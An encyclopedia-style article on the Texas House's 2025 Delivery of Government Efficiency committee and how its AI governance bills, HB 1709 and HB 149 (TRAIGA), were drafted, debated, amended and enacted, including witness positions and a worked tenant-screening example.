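# The Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency and the AI Bills of 2025

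## The committee, its members and the first AI bill

The Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency was a standing committee of the Texas House of Representatives in the 89th Legislature, whose regular session ran from January to early June 2025. It had 13 members, and its chair was Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, a suburb between Dallas and Fort Worth. The committee dealt with state agencies, open records, privacy and cybersecurity, and was the House's main forum for bills on artificial intelligence (AI). The best known of these is House Bill 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which covers the use of AI by companies and government bodies and took effect on January 1, 2026. Capriglione's first attempt at such a law, HB 1709, was much broader and died in the same committee.

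### Creation, name and jurisdiction

At the start of each regular session, the Texas House adopts new rules that determine which committees exist. On January 23, 2025, the House voted 116 to 23 for House Resolution 4, a rules package by Todd Hunter, a Corpus Christi Republican, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas House has new rules in place for session*. The resolution abolished six committees and created two, Intergovernmental Affairs and Delivery of Government Efficiency. The Office of the House Parliamentarians' *Synopsis of Proposed Changes to the House Rules of Procedure* lists the efficiency committee's jurisdiction as new general authority over waste, fraud and abuse; the jurisdiction of an earlier committee on government transparency and operations; and authority over science and technology, including the jurisdiction of a select committee on AI that Capriglione chaired in 2024.

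"Delivery of Government Efficiency" shares the initials DOGE with the federal Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting project that Elon Musk led. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas House wants to form DOGE committee to research governmental efficiency* noted that President Trump had signed the order setting up the federal body on January 20, three days before the House vote. The rule creating the Texas committee doesn't explain the name, but the Texas Observer's *Speaker Burrows Remodels Texas House with All-Republican Chairs* called the committee a nod to Musk's effort. Russell (2025), in *Inaugural Texas House DOGE committee hearing establishes authority*, also traced the name to Musk. Capriglione promised a scalpel for inefficiency and a sledgehammer for fraud. The hearing itself sounds fairly ordinary, with agencies telling members what they needed and what they could do better.

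The committee's list of subjects mattered more for AI policy than its name. House rules require the speaker, the chamber's presiding officer, to send each bill to a committee with jurisdiction over its subject, and forbid sending it to two committees at once. Rule 3, in the Texas House of Representatives' *House Journal* (2025), gave the new committee 14 areas. Two were the use of AI and other technology by state agencies and the promotion of such technology within the state. A third, "the uses of artificial intelligence and emerging technology", was not limited to government, so it covered bills regulating private companies' AI. A fourth was the application of AI to employment, health care, homeland and national security, and transportation. Its wording comes almost unchanged from the 2024 select committee's instructions, which appear in LexBlog's *Texas House Speaker Creates Select Committee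 on AI and Emerging Technologies* (2024).

The committee's jurisdiction also covered privacy, identity theft and cybersecurity. It oversaw the Department of Information Resources (DIR), which is the state's technology agency; the Texas Space Commission; and the Sunset Advisory Commission, which reviews whether state agencies should continue to exist. An AI bill that also touched personal data or state computer systems therefore fit within this one committee's jurisdiction.

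### Members and workload

The new rules reserved every committee chair for the majority party and every vice chair for the minority. Speaker Dustin Burrows announced the appointments on February 13, as reported in The Texas Tribune's *Texas House committee assignments extend power of experienced GOP leaders* (2025). Under Capriglione and the vice chair, Salman Bhojani, a Democrat from Euless, sat eight Republicans and five Democrats, counting the two leaders. Texas Policy Research's *Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency* gives the full membership:

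| Party | Members |
|---|---|
| Republican (8) | Giovanni Capriglione (chair), Daniel Alders, Briscoe Cain, David Cook, Pat Curry, Mike Olcott, Tony Tinderholt, Ellen Troxclair |
| Democratic (5) | Salman Bhojani (vice chair), Rhetta Bowers, Liz Campos, Linda Garcia, Ana-Maria Rodríguez Ramos |

Not all of the committee's Republicans were allies of the speaker. Cook had run against Burrows for speaker, and Tinderholt had tried to delay the vote on the House rules, complaining that they gave Democrats more power. The rules required chairs to consult vice chairs on scheduling and allowed vice chairs to propose bills for consideration and witnesses to invite. Minutes of the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency (2025) for April 2 show that Bhojani offered the replacement text of HB 149 and later took the chair while Capriglione presented bills of his own.

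The House referred 172 measures to the committee during the session, and the committee voted out 79 of them in 24 meetings, according to Texas Policy Research's *House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency*. BillTrack50's *Texas House Delivery of Government Efficiency Committee* also lists 172 referrals, and Treon's *Texas DOGE Committee* gives the same total. The numbers of measures voted out and meetings held come from Texas Policy Research alone.

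AI bills were a small part of this workload. Treon counted 57 technology bills among the 172, including bills on cybersecurity and a state bitcoin reserve. Much of the rest concerned open records, agency rules and the working conditions of state employees, including one bill on reimbursing them for groceries eaten on official trips. Two bills that did not pass drew more directly on the federal DOGE. One would have given its name to the Sunset Advisory Commission, and the other would have ordered a study of its methods.

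### How a bill moves

A member files a bill, and the speaker refers it to a committee. At a public hearing, the committee's chair lays out the bill, its author explains it, and witnesses testify or register a position. The committee rarely votes right away. On April 2, for example, it took testimony on 14 bills and left all of them pending. Members often make changes through a committee substitute, a full replacement text that the committee adopts in place of the original bill. If the committee votes to report the bill, it goes to the Calendars Committee, which decides whether and when the full House will take it up. If the House passes the bill, it goes to the Senate and through a committee there. If the Senate changes the text, the House can accept the changes or ask for a conference committee to negotiate a common version. The final text goes to the governor. The Texas Legislature's *Summary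 of Committee Action* (2025) shows that HB 149 cleared its first committee within a week of its hearing, which was on March 26, with a favorable report on April 2.

Witnesses can register for a bill, against it or "on" it. Those who testify "on" a bill register no position, but they may still have one. For example, a person who wants one clause rewritten may well register "on" the bill.

### Capriglione's earlier work on AI

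Capriglione had been legislating on AI since the previous session. In 2023 he carried HB 2060, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 12 and which created a seven-member Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council, according to Akin Gump's *Texas House Bill 2060* (2023). The law concerned only the state's own use of AI. Agencies had to inventory their automated decision systems, and according to the Texas Senate Research Center's bill analysis, each entry had to include the system's name and vendor, what it could do, what data it used, and how it might affect Texans' legal rights. The council would review these inventories, consider whether state government needed a code of ethics for AI, and report to the legislature by December 1, 2024.

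Abbott filled four of the council's seats in February 2024 with a former US attorney, the chief information officer of the Texas A&M University System, a cybersecurity expert and the director of a Rice University institute, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Appoints Four To Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council* (2024). The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, reported that Capriglione and the Republican senator Tan Parker co-chaired the council. The council was designed to be temporary and ended on January 1, 2025.

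The select committee had a wider brief. Speaker Dade Phelan created it on April 2, 2024, with Capriglione as chair and four other members, and asked it to examine AI in the private as well as the public sector and to recommend legislation. Its first report was due within seven weeks, and the committee met the deadline with help from AI. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI* describes how the committee used software to transcribe the recording of a five-and-a-half-hour hearing, then used a language model to suggest a table of contents and summarize the testimony. The Texas House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) lists Katy Aldredge as the committee's clerk, and she later became clerk of the 2025 committee.

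Capriglione also chaired the legislature's Innovation and Technology Caucus, which had asked outside groups for ideas on AI policy in January 2024. Before the 2025 session, he emailed those groups a 41-page draft bill. The draft followed their recommendation to regulate only high-risk systems, according to Government Technology's *State Legislator Reveals AI Regulation Bill Draft*.

### HB 1709

Capriglione filed the finished version, HB 1709, on December 23, 2024. It was modeled on bills against discrimination by AI that a working group of lawmakers from many states, led by the Connecticut Democratic senator James Maroney, had been developing. Capriglione had worked closely with the group, according to MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025). Colorado had enacted the first law against discrimination by AI in 2024.

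This model depends on which systems count as high-risk. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 1709) defines a high-risk system as one that is a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision". A consequential decision is one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost or terms of, any of 13 things. The 13 include jobs, housing, insurance, health care, financial services, education, parole decisions and voting.

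The definition of "substantial factor" was stricter than the term suggests. A factor qualified only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. If a large landlord screened tenants with an AI score but gave more weight to income, the system would fall outside the definition even if the score led to many rejections. The draft that Capriglione had circulated, also titled *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, had required only a contributing factor.

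The bill's definition of "consumer" also excluded anyone acting in an employment context, yet its list of consequential decisions affecting consumers included employment. It is hard to tell from the text how far the bill would have protected a job applicant.

The bill's central duty was to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful discrimination against a protected group through the use of an AI system. The definition did not mention intent. Developers, who build a system, and deployers, who put it into use, each had further obligations. Distributors who sold someone else's system had to pull it from the market if they learned that it broke the rules.

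A developer had to give each deployer a written report before handing over a high-risk system. The report had to cover:

- the system's proper uses, known limitations and measured performance;
- the risks of discrimination from its intended or likely use;
- the kind of data behind it, and the checks on that data;
- suitable principles, processes and staffing for the deployer's own risk policy.

Developers of generative AI also had to keep detailed records of their training data. A deployer had to complete an impact assessment every year, and again within 90 days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after the system's last use. If a deployer learned that a system had caused discrimination, it had to notify the authorities and the people affected. Both developers and deployers needed a risk management policy. A deployer that put its own brand on a high-risk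 system, or substantially modified it, took on a developer's duties.

The bill would have required that consumers be told, before or during any interaction with a high-risk system, that they were dealing with AI, what decision it might make about them and which factors it would use. This disclosure would have been required even where the use of AI was obvious. Consumers could also have appealed a decision that harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and asked the deployer to explain the system's part in it.

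HB 1709 would also have banned some uses of AI, whether or not the system was high-risk. The bans covered manipulation likely to cause significant harm, social scoring (rating people by their behavior or personal characteristics), identifying individuals from biometric data and images gathered online, and producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The bill would have exempted small businesses, as the federal government defines them, from the whole chapter, including the bans. Companies could have tested AI systems under relaxed rules for up to 36 months in a program called a regulatory sandbox. A new state AI council could have adopted standards for ethical AI development.

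Only the attorney general could sue. The office first had to give 30 days' notice, and a developer or deployer could avoid a lawsuit by fixing the problem in that time, documenting the fix and changing its policies where necessary. Fines ran from $50,000 to $100,000 for a violation that was not fixed, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for a banned use or a violation that could not be fixed. A company that continued the violation faced fines of $2,000 to $40,000 a day. State agencies could suspend or revoke the license of anyone they regulated who engaged in a banned use.

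HB 1709 quickly drew opposition. In early January, Meyer (2025) reported in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill* that critics expected the bill to stall American progress in AI. The bill sat for almost twelve weeks before the speaker referred it to Capriglione's committee on March 14, 2025, the last action listed in BillTrack50's *TX HB1709*. The committee never held a hearing on it, and the bill died when the session ended on June 2.

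March 14 was also the deadline for filing bills, and that day Capriglione filed a replacement, HB 149, which kept HB 1709's title but dropped the high-risk category and most of the duties on private companies. The speaker sent it to the committee the same day. Capriglione did not immediately explain the changes when Pluribus News asked for comment for *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*. Spencer Ward, executive director of the technology caucus, called the new text "a better reflection of the stakeholder input" of the previous months but did not say which stakeholders had influenced it. A month earlier, Capriglione had still been defending HB 1709 to the same outlet, citing algorithmic bias and censorship as valid reasons for Texans to demand accountability.

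## What supporters, critics and industry asked for

On March 26, 2025, twelve days after Capriglione filed HB 149, the committee took it up as the last of eleven bills. Bhojani took the chair while Capriglione presented the bill. Seven people testified, Capriglione made a closing statement, and the committee left the bill pending without objection, according to the minutes of the Texas House (2025).

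Nora Cox, chief executive of the Texas e-Health Alliance, a health technology group, wrote to the committee that a substitute was already in development (Texas House, *Compilation of Public Comments*, 2025). The version before the witnesses banned the intentional use of AI to manipulate people, discriminate unlawfully or discriminate by political viewpoint. It also restricted government uses of AI and created a regulatory sandbox and an advisory council.

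The House had rewritten and passed the bill by the time the Senate Committee on Business and Commerce held its own hearing on May 1. The table combines the Texas House's *Witness List* (2025) with the Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2025).

| Position | House, March 26 | Senate, May 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Testified for | David Dunmoyer (Texas Public Policy Foundation), Tanner Jones (Cicero Action), Haseeb Abdullah (self) | David Dunmoyer (Texas Public Policy Foundation), Dominic Cruciani (self) |
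| Testified against | James Czerniawski (Americans for Prosperity) | None |
| Testified "on" | Renzo Soto (TechNet), Glenn Hamer (Texas Association of Business), Albert Betts (Insurance Council of Texas) | Renzo Soto (TechNet), Glenn Hamer (Texas Association of Business), Ann Baddour (Texas Appleseed), Petrus Wassdorf (Clearview AI) |
| Registered for, did not speak | Clifford Sparks (City of Dallas), Lisa Atkinson (self) | Christine Wright (City of San Antonio), John Wood (self and American Adjuster Association) |
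| Registered "on", did not speak | Amanda Crawford, Jennie Hoelscher and John Hoffman (DIR), Rebekah Chenelle (Dallas Regional Chamber), Nora Cox (Texas e-Health Alliance), Darren Ferguson (self) | Jennie Hoelscher and John Hoffman (DIR), Esther Chavez (Office of the Attorney General), Samuel Sheetz (self and Americans for Prosperity), Jorge Martinez (self and the LIBRE Initiative) |

DIR had a practical stake in the bill because it would house the new council and run the sandbox. Agency staff often register "on" a bill so that members can ask them for facts. The Texas House's *Witness List* (2025) for HB 2818, Capriglione's bill on an AI division within DIR, shows that the same three DIR officials registered "on" that bill the same day.

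### The case for the bill

Capriglione told NY1 (2025) in April that the bill had been "a delicate balancing act" between continued innovation and AI's "significant potential risks". He had made much the same case in December for HB 1709, a much larger earlier version of the bill, promising "a proactive approach to addressing the challenges and opportunities of AI", according to Texas Scorecard's *Texas Lawmaker Proposes Measure to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Development*. He also told NY1 that such a framework had "not really gone very far in other states". Most similar bills had stalled, though Colorado's had become law.

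After the legislature passed HB 149, Capriglione called it the nation's most robust "outcomes-based" framework for AI, according to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. That description doesn't fit the bill's approach to discrimination very well. The Texas House's *Bill Analysis* cites testimony that unchecked AI systems may "inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make erroneous decisions that hurt consumers. But the filed bill banned intentional discrimination and provided that disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for a protected group, intended or not, was not enough to prove intent. If a hiring system rejected far more women than men because of a flaw nobody had noticed, that outcome alone would not break the law.

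Dunmoyer, who directs a technology campaign at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, was the bill's most prominent outside supporter. He argued largely from predictability, saying that the bill gave industry "clear rules of the road and protection against a litigious hellscape", according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). He also described its aim as "compliance rather than punishment". Enforcement stayed with the attorney general alone, and companies still had time to fix violations first. Texans could file complaints about suspected violations through a new online portal.

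The Dallas Express reported that Dunmoyer told senators the bill had taken years to develop and that businesses were leaving states that had "moved fast and broke things legislatively". He named no such business in the reported remarks. Cruciani, a litigation attorney, argued that existing legal frameworks were outdated. He called AI development in Texas "the Wild West" and the bill "a new sheriff", according to the Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Houston LLC Chair Dominic Cruciani Testifies in Support of HB 149*. Dunmoyer also compared the attorney general to a sheriff.

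Jones, of the advocacy group Cicero Action, and Abdullah, who represented himself, also testified for the bill in the House. Abdullah registered in favor of HB 2818 the same day.

The Insights Association, a trade group for market research companies with more than 370 members in Texas, supported HB 149 in writing. Its chief executive, Melanie Courtright, would have preferred federal regulation but called the bill "a sensible, measured approach at the state level". She liked that it targeted knowing abuse and that the sandbox would give companies and regulators time to learn. She contrasted the bill with European-style precautionary regulation, which she thought would stifle competition.

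### Free-market objections

Free-market groups had got much of what they wanted before the hearing. Texas Policy Research (2024) published a December 2024 letter to Texas lawmakers in which 24 people, including Grover Norquist of Americans for Tax Reform and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, opposed the draft that became HB 1709. The signatories argued that the draft copied California and Colorado, and that its compliance costs and penalties would drive investment out of Texas. They noted that Colorado's governor had voiced concerns about his state's law as soon as it was enacted and had urged Congress to set a national standard. They also wanted more protection for open-source AI, and warned that small companies would struggle with costs that large ones could absorb. This last complaint did not apply to HB 1709 as Capriglione filed it, because the bill exempted small businesses.

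Pluribus News attributes the March rewrite to criticism from business and free-market groups. Czerniawski, a policy analyst at the free-market group Americans for Prosperity, had signed the letter. In written testimony for the March 26 hearing, Czerniawski (2025) praised Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and for focusing on government use of AI. He still asked the committee not to advance the bill in its current form.

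He objected mainly to the provision on political viewpoint discrimination, which *H.B. No. 149* defined as intentionally limiting a person's ability to express or receive speech "based solely on the person's political beliefs, opinions, or affiliation". Czerniawski argued that the bill treated political viewpoint as a protected class and would stop social media companies from using AI in parts of their content moderation. Those companies have First Amendment rights, he wrote, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognized their editorial discretion. He also argued that Texas would spend taxpayers' money defending the provision in court. The justices sent *Moody* back to the lower courts without striking down the Texas law at issue, but the majority's reasoning favors Czerniawski's argument.

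He was less convincing when he argued that the bill was inconsistent because it protected political viewpoints but did not treat disparate impact as proof of intent. The filed version counted only intentional limits on speech as viewpoint discrimination, so the two provisions were consistent.

Czerniawski thought lawmakers worried about censorship should restrain government rather than platforms. As evidence of the danger from government, he cited *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials pressing social media companies to remove content. The Supreme Court decided that case on standing, without ruling on whether the pressure was lawful. He recommended separate legislation on the subject. For AI, he preferred Utah's sandbox and the "right to compute" proposals in Montana and New Hampshire, which he said constrained government by requiring narrowly tailored rules. He also pointed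 to Virginia, where the governor had just vetoed a bill similar to HB 1709 and said that existing laws protected consumers.

Czerniawski was the only witness against the bill, but NetChoice, the trade association for internet companies that brought the *Moody* case, also submitted testimony opposing it. NetChoice accepted the limits on government and the narrow provisions against child sexual abuse material. It shared Czerniawski's view of the viewpoint provision. It also argued that an unclear definition of "intent" could leave the developer of a general-purpose chatbot liable for the intent of a user who prompts it to produce something illegal. NetChoice also warned of a growing patchwork of state laws while the Trump administration was still working on a federal policy.

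Members seem to have had doubts about the viewpoint provision too. According to LegiPlex's *House Delivery of Government Efficiency Committee Mar 26th, 2025* (2025), some raised concerns about political viewpoint discrimination and about local preemption, which would stop cities and counties from making their own AI regulations. This evidence is weak because the summary is machine-written and names no member, and the official minutes don't record questions. Czerniawski's testimony makes it plausible that members raised the viewpoint concern. The two cities on the witness lists, Dallas and San Antonio, both registered in support of the bill, even though preemption would limit their powers.

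Cost became a bigger issue after the committee rewrote the bill. Texas Policy Research's *HB 149* recommended a "no" vote unless lawmakers amended it, citing a projected cost of $25 million through August 2027 and 20 new state employees. Twelve of them would work on enforcement for the attorney general and eight would work at DIR. The group feared that even an advisory council could gradually expand its role, especially if its mandate included something as open-ended as ethics. It asked for:

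- a review of the council by 2030, and a vote within five years on whether to keep the enforcement provisions;
- an exemption for non-commercial open-source developers whose systems are not in public or commercial use;
- lighter rules for small firms, such as those with fewer than 25 employees or under $10 million in revenue;
- a limit on the attorney general's investigative demands, so that they would reach only systems already in use and suspected of causing harm;
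- permission to use publicly available images and video in research and testing without breaking the rules on biometric data.

Americans for Prosperity softened its position after the House rewrote the bill. Sheetz, its legislative director, registered "on" HB 149 in the Senate, where nobody registered against it. Other critics still objected. State representative Brian Harrison, a Republican from Midlothian, told NY1 that a "hyper regulatory approach" would put the country at a disadvantage against China. Thierer thought the final bill had improved but still regulated AI commerce and speech too heavily, and he predicted a court challenge.

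### What industry groups wanted

The industry witnesses mostly avoided taking sides. Soto, of the technology trade group TechNet, testified "on" HB 149 but for HB 2818 on the same day, so his neutrality on HB 149 was probably deliberate. He also testified "on" HB 149 in the Senate, as did Hamer, president of the Texas Association of Business, in both chambers. Hamer told senators that Texas was already becoming a world leader in AI, according to The Dallas Express.

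In comments submitted by Holly Deshields, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group for enterprise software companies, asked the House committee to consider how the bans on certain uses of AI would affect companies at different points in the AI supply chain. For instance, one company may build a model and another may sell a product based on it to a third. The alliance promised details later. Chenelle, who follows public policy for the Dallas Regional Chamber, registered in March but did not speak. At a conference in May, she warned that companies faced "a patchwork of emerging rules across different jurisdictions", according to Dallas Innovates' *What Happens in Texas*.

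The Texas e-Health Alliance made the most specific requests. Cox thought it unclear whether "government agencies" included local governments, which mattered to public hospitals because the bill put extra duties on government. She proposed a definition limited to state agencies, universities and certain courts. She pointed out that the rules on telling patients about AI made no allowance for emergencies or for people, such as children, who need someone else to receive the notice. Her draft would have let providers give the notice with their usual privacy notice or, in an emergency, give it after treatment. She also questioned why companies should report every quarter when they could stay in the sandbox for up to 36 months.

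Insurers had a more basic problem with the earlier bill, HB 1709. Texas law lets insurers consider age, gender, location and disability when deciding whom to cover, if they rely on sound actuarial principles. Mitchell Williams' *Texas Legislature Considering Sweeping AI Bill* argued that HB 1709 had no matching exemption and directly conflicted with the Insurance Code. The Insurance Council of Texas, whose members include more than 400 insurance companies, sent Capriglione comments on his draft before the session, and Betts testified "on" HB 149 for the council.

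The conflict may have been less direct than that. HB 1709 covered only unlawful discrimination, so an insurer could have argued that it didn't apply to practices allowed by the Insurance Code. Insurers would still have preferred an explicit exemption to relying on that argument. The Senate committee later exempted insurers and federally insured financial institutions, according to TCJL's *AI Legislation Heads for Senate Floor*.

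Clearview AI appeared only in the Senate, where Wassdorf testified "on" the bill for the company. Clearview sells facial recognition based on images gathered from the internet, and its business depends on the kind of data that the biometric provisions covered.

### Consumer and digital rights groups

No consumer or civil-rights organization testified or registered at the House hearing. The groups that commented elsewhere disagreed about how good the bill was, but several wanted more protection than it offered.

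Consumer Reports' *statement on the unveiling of a draft Texas artificial intelligence bill* welcomed the draft of HB 1709 because it addressed discrimination by AI. In it, policy analyst Grace Gedye wanted the bill strengthened so that Texans would get the information they needed and could defend their rights "when AI systems help make high-stakes decisions about their lives", such as whether they get a loan or an apartment and how much they pay for insurance. The group also cited its own survey, in which most Americans were uncomfortable with AI in decisions about jobs, housing and health care. The March rewrite instead dropped most of the duties on private companies.

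Kevin Welch, president of the digital rights group EFF-Austin, liked HB 149's focus on "real harms and not hypothetical sci-fi scenarios". Fortune (2025) had drawn a similar contrast between HB 1709 and a California bill on catastrophic risks, which that state's governor vetoed in 2024. But Welch objected that HB 149 would not let people sue companies that violated their rights. He told The Texas Tribune that laws like this often amount to "a lot of nice words and sentiments" without protecting anyone.

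The bill's supporters and its consumer critics disagreed most clearly about private lawsuits. Dunmoyer counted protection from lawsuits among the bill's main benefits, while Welch thought lawsuits were needed to enforce it effectively. People can report violations through the complaint portal, but they still depend on the attorney general to act. Private lawsuits would remove that dependence, though they would also expose companies to weak or opportunistic claims. HB 1709 had not allowed private lawsuits either, so their absence did not result from the narrowing of the bill.

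Baddour, who directs work on fair financial services at the public-interest group Texas Appleseed, raised concerns about oversight of the sandbox at the Senate hearing. She did not necessarily oppose the bill but worried that it "could be hard to see when problematic practices are happening" until they had done harm. She suggested giving the new council authority to examine participants. Cox, by contrast, had questioned even quarterly reporting in March. Baddour's worry seems more serious, because companies choose what goes into a quarterly report, and an examiner could look for what they left out.

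The Transparency Coalition (TCAI), a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was more positive. When the House passed the bill in April, TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate* (2025) described its key elements as largely limited to government systems. The coalition still urged Abbott to sign the final version. Its co-founder Jai Jaisimha called the bill "an important first step" and saw its passage as evidence that AI regulation need not be partisan.

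## How the bill changed on the disputed points

The committee took up HB 149 again on April 2, 2025, a week after the hearing. Bhojani offered a substitute that replaced the entire bill, and the members adopted it without objection. They took no testimony on the new text before voting 13 to 0 to send it to the full House, according to the minutes of the Texas House Committee on Delivery of Government Efficiency. The later votes in the table come from LegiScan's *TX HB149* (2025), except the Senate committee's vote, which the Texas Legislature printed with the Senate substitute.

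| Date (2025) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| April 2 | House committee reports the House substitute | 13–0 |
| April 22 | House gives preliminary approval after one amendment | 137–10 |
| April 23 | House passes the bill after a second amendment | 146–3 |
| May 21 | Senate committee reports the Senate substitute | 11–0 |
| May 23 | Senate passes the bill after three amendments | 31–0 |
| May 30 | House accepts the Senate's changes | 121–17 |
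| June 22 | Governor Abbott signs the bill | n/a |

Capriglione offered both House amendments, and each passed 147 to 0. Charles Schwertner, the bill's Senate sponsor, offered all three Senate amendments. The Senate mostly made the bill easier on companies. It is unclear why opposition in the House grew from three members to 17 between April and May.

The official analyses don't explain the changes either. The Texas House analysis compares the filed version with the House substitute point by point but gives no reasons. The Texas Senate Research Center repeated the original statement of the bill's purpose when it described the Senate substitute. Several changes closely match what witnesses requested, but no source shows that a request caused any of them.

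### Discrimination and decisions about individuals

The core of the discrimination ban did not change between filing and signature. Both the filed bill and the final law prohibit anyone from building or using AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. In both, disparate impact alone does not prove intent, but it can serve as evidence. For instance, the attorney general could use unequal results together with emails showing that the company wanted to exclude a group. The ban also covers job applicants, because it does not depend on the bill's definition of "consumer", which excludes people acting in an employment context.

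The House substitute added an exemption for insurers and for developers of the AI systems they use. Insurers had complained that HB 1709 lacked one. The exemption applies only if the insurer is already subject to other laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. It covers only insurance services, so an insurer that screens job applicants with AI must still obey the ban. The House committee exempted insurers seven weeks before the Senate committee acted, but the Texas Civil Justice League, a business group that seeks to limit lawsuits, credited the Senate committee with exempting both insurers and banks.

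The Senate added a provision that treats a federally insured financial institution as complying with the discrimination ban if it complies with all federal and state banking laws. This protection is weaker than the insurers' exemption because a bank that broke a banking law could lose it.

TCJL considered the ban a big improvement on the "far vaguer" original draft but still disliked the definition of a protected class, which the House substitute had added. The definition lists race, color, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability, and covers any other "characteristic, quality, belief, or status" that civil rights laws protect. TCJL feared that an ambitious attorney general could sue an employer whose software rejected an applicant for belonging to a group with opposing values, on the theory that this violated the applicant's First Amendment rights. Such a suit seems unlikely to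 succeed against a private employer, because the First Amendment restrains government. That obstacle would not apply to a claim based on religion, which the definition names.

The House substitute also removed the filed version's only individual remedy, and neither chamber restored it. A consumer could have appealed an AI system's decision that harmed their health, welfare, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer would also have had to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was limited because the bill set no deadline and named no one to hear the appeal, and a company could have argued that an employee, rather than the AI system, had made the decision. Still, it would have given people some of the information that Consumer Reports wanted them to have.

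The same substitute dropped a ban on AI systems that intentionally use deceptive trade practices, though the state's general law against such practices remained in place. The substitute kept the ban on intentionally using AI to encourage suicide, other self-harm, violence or crime.

#### A tenant-screening example

Suppose a large landlord uses an AI tool to score rental applicants, and the tool rejects 40% of Black applicants but 20% of white applicants. Nobody intended this difference. It arises because the tool gives heavy weight to old eviction filings, including ones that courts dismissed, and Black applicants in its data have more of these filings.

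HB 1709 would have treated the tool as high-risk if its score outweighed every other factor in the landlord's decision, and would then have required risk reports, yearly assessments and notice to applicants. If the landlord discovered unlawful discrimination, it would have had to notify the authorities and the people affected. HB 1709 itself would not have required intent, but the discrimination would still have had to be unlawful. An unintended disparity can be unlawful in housing, because the Supreme Court held in a 2015 case against Texas's housing agency that the federal Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact.

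Under the filed version of HB 149, the landlord would not have needed to assess the tool or tell applicants about it. The disparity alone would not have broken the law. A rejected applicant could still have tried to appeal and asked for an explanation, which might have revealed the role of the eviction filings.

The final law gives the applicant neither right. They can complain to the attorney general, who can demand information about the tool's data, outputs and performance but cannot pursue a violation without evidence of intent. The applicant can still sue under federal housing law, but they would first have to find out that a tool had scored them and that it rejected Black applicants more often. The Texas law does not require the landlord to disclose either fact.

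HB 149 is less clear about a landlord who learns of the disparity and keeps using the tool, because the bill does not define intent. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has required proof that officials acted because of a harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts used the same test, a landlord who knew about the disparity but kept the tool because it was cheap would probably not violate the law.

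### Political viewpoints and online platforms

The provision on political viewpoint discrimination changed more than any other. The filed version banned AI systems that intentionally caused such discrimination. It also barred online platforms from using AI to block, demonetize or otherwise discriminate against users based on their political speech. It made exceptions for illegal speech, credible threats, obscenity, unlawful deepfakes and violations of intellectual property rights.

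The House substitute kept the provision but broadened it in one way and narrowed it in another. It banned using AI on a platform to intentionally "block, ban, remove" or otherwise limit an individual, without repeating that the reason had to be political. Read literally, this could have covered blocking an ordinary spammer. The substitute also added an exception for speech that violated a developer's or deployer's published terms of service. Platforms write their own terms, so they could have avoided much of the ban by changing them.

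On April 22, Capriglione's amendment on the House floor replaced the whole section with a ban on developing or deploying AI with the "sole intent" of impairing rights that the US Constitution guarantees. This rule is much narrower because the Constitution mostly restrains government, so a private platform that removes a post rarely infringes anyone's constitutional rights. Even where a right is at stake, a developer with any other purpose could deny that impairing it was its sole intent. Schwertner's amendment later added that the section does not create or expand any constitutional right.

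The House's removal of the viewpoint ban gave Czerniawski and NetChoice what they had asked for on this point. The bill still touches on the original concern in the duties of the new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council, which can evaluate whether technology companies use AI tools designed to censor competitors or users. TCJL's summary of the Senate substitute continued to list the ban in May, about a month after the House removed it.

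Capriglione's second amendment, on April 23, added a ban on intentionally developing or distributing a chatbot "capable of" sexual conversation while imitating a child. Earlier versions of the bill had already banned AI systems built solely to produce child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The Senate changed the amendment's wording to a system that "engages in" such conversations. Under the House wording, a developer might have had to worry about anything a user could get a general-purpose chatbot to write.

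### Limits on government and the duty to disclose AI

HB 1709 would have banned social scoring by anyone, but HB 149 applied the ban only to government from the start. The filed version of HB 149 banned a social score only if it led to all three of these harms: unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context, unjustified or disproportionate treatment, and infringement of a legal right. The House substitute broadened the ban to cover scores that could cause any one of them. But it also required that the government intend to assign a social score or something similar, so an agency could argue that it had built a fraud-risk rating for some other purpose.

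The law also restricts government's use of AI to identify specific people from biometric data or from images gathered online. The House substitute limited the ban to cases where the person has not consented. In every version, the ban applies only if the practice would infringe a legal right, so it doesn't prohibit facial recognition in general. The substitute also excluded photographs, and any data generated from them, from its definition of biometric data. The ban therefore doesn't seem to cover a police system that searches the state's own driver's license photos, which don't come from a public source.

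Private companies fall under an older Texas law that requires them to inform people and get their consent before capturing fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for a commercial purpose. HB 149 exempted AI training from that law unless the purpose was to identify a specific person, and the House substitute made a violation of the older law a violation of HB 149 as well. The Senate then exempted AI used to prevent fraud, harassment and other illegal activity, or to investigate and prosecute those responsible. In every version of the bill, a photo's presence online did not by itself count as consent, but the Senate added an exception for photos that people had made public themselves.

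Clearview AI testified "on" the bill three weeks before the Senate substitute appeared. The exemption for investigations could help a company that sells facial recognition, but there is no evidence that Clearview asked for it.

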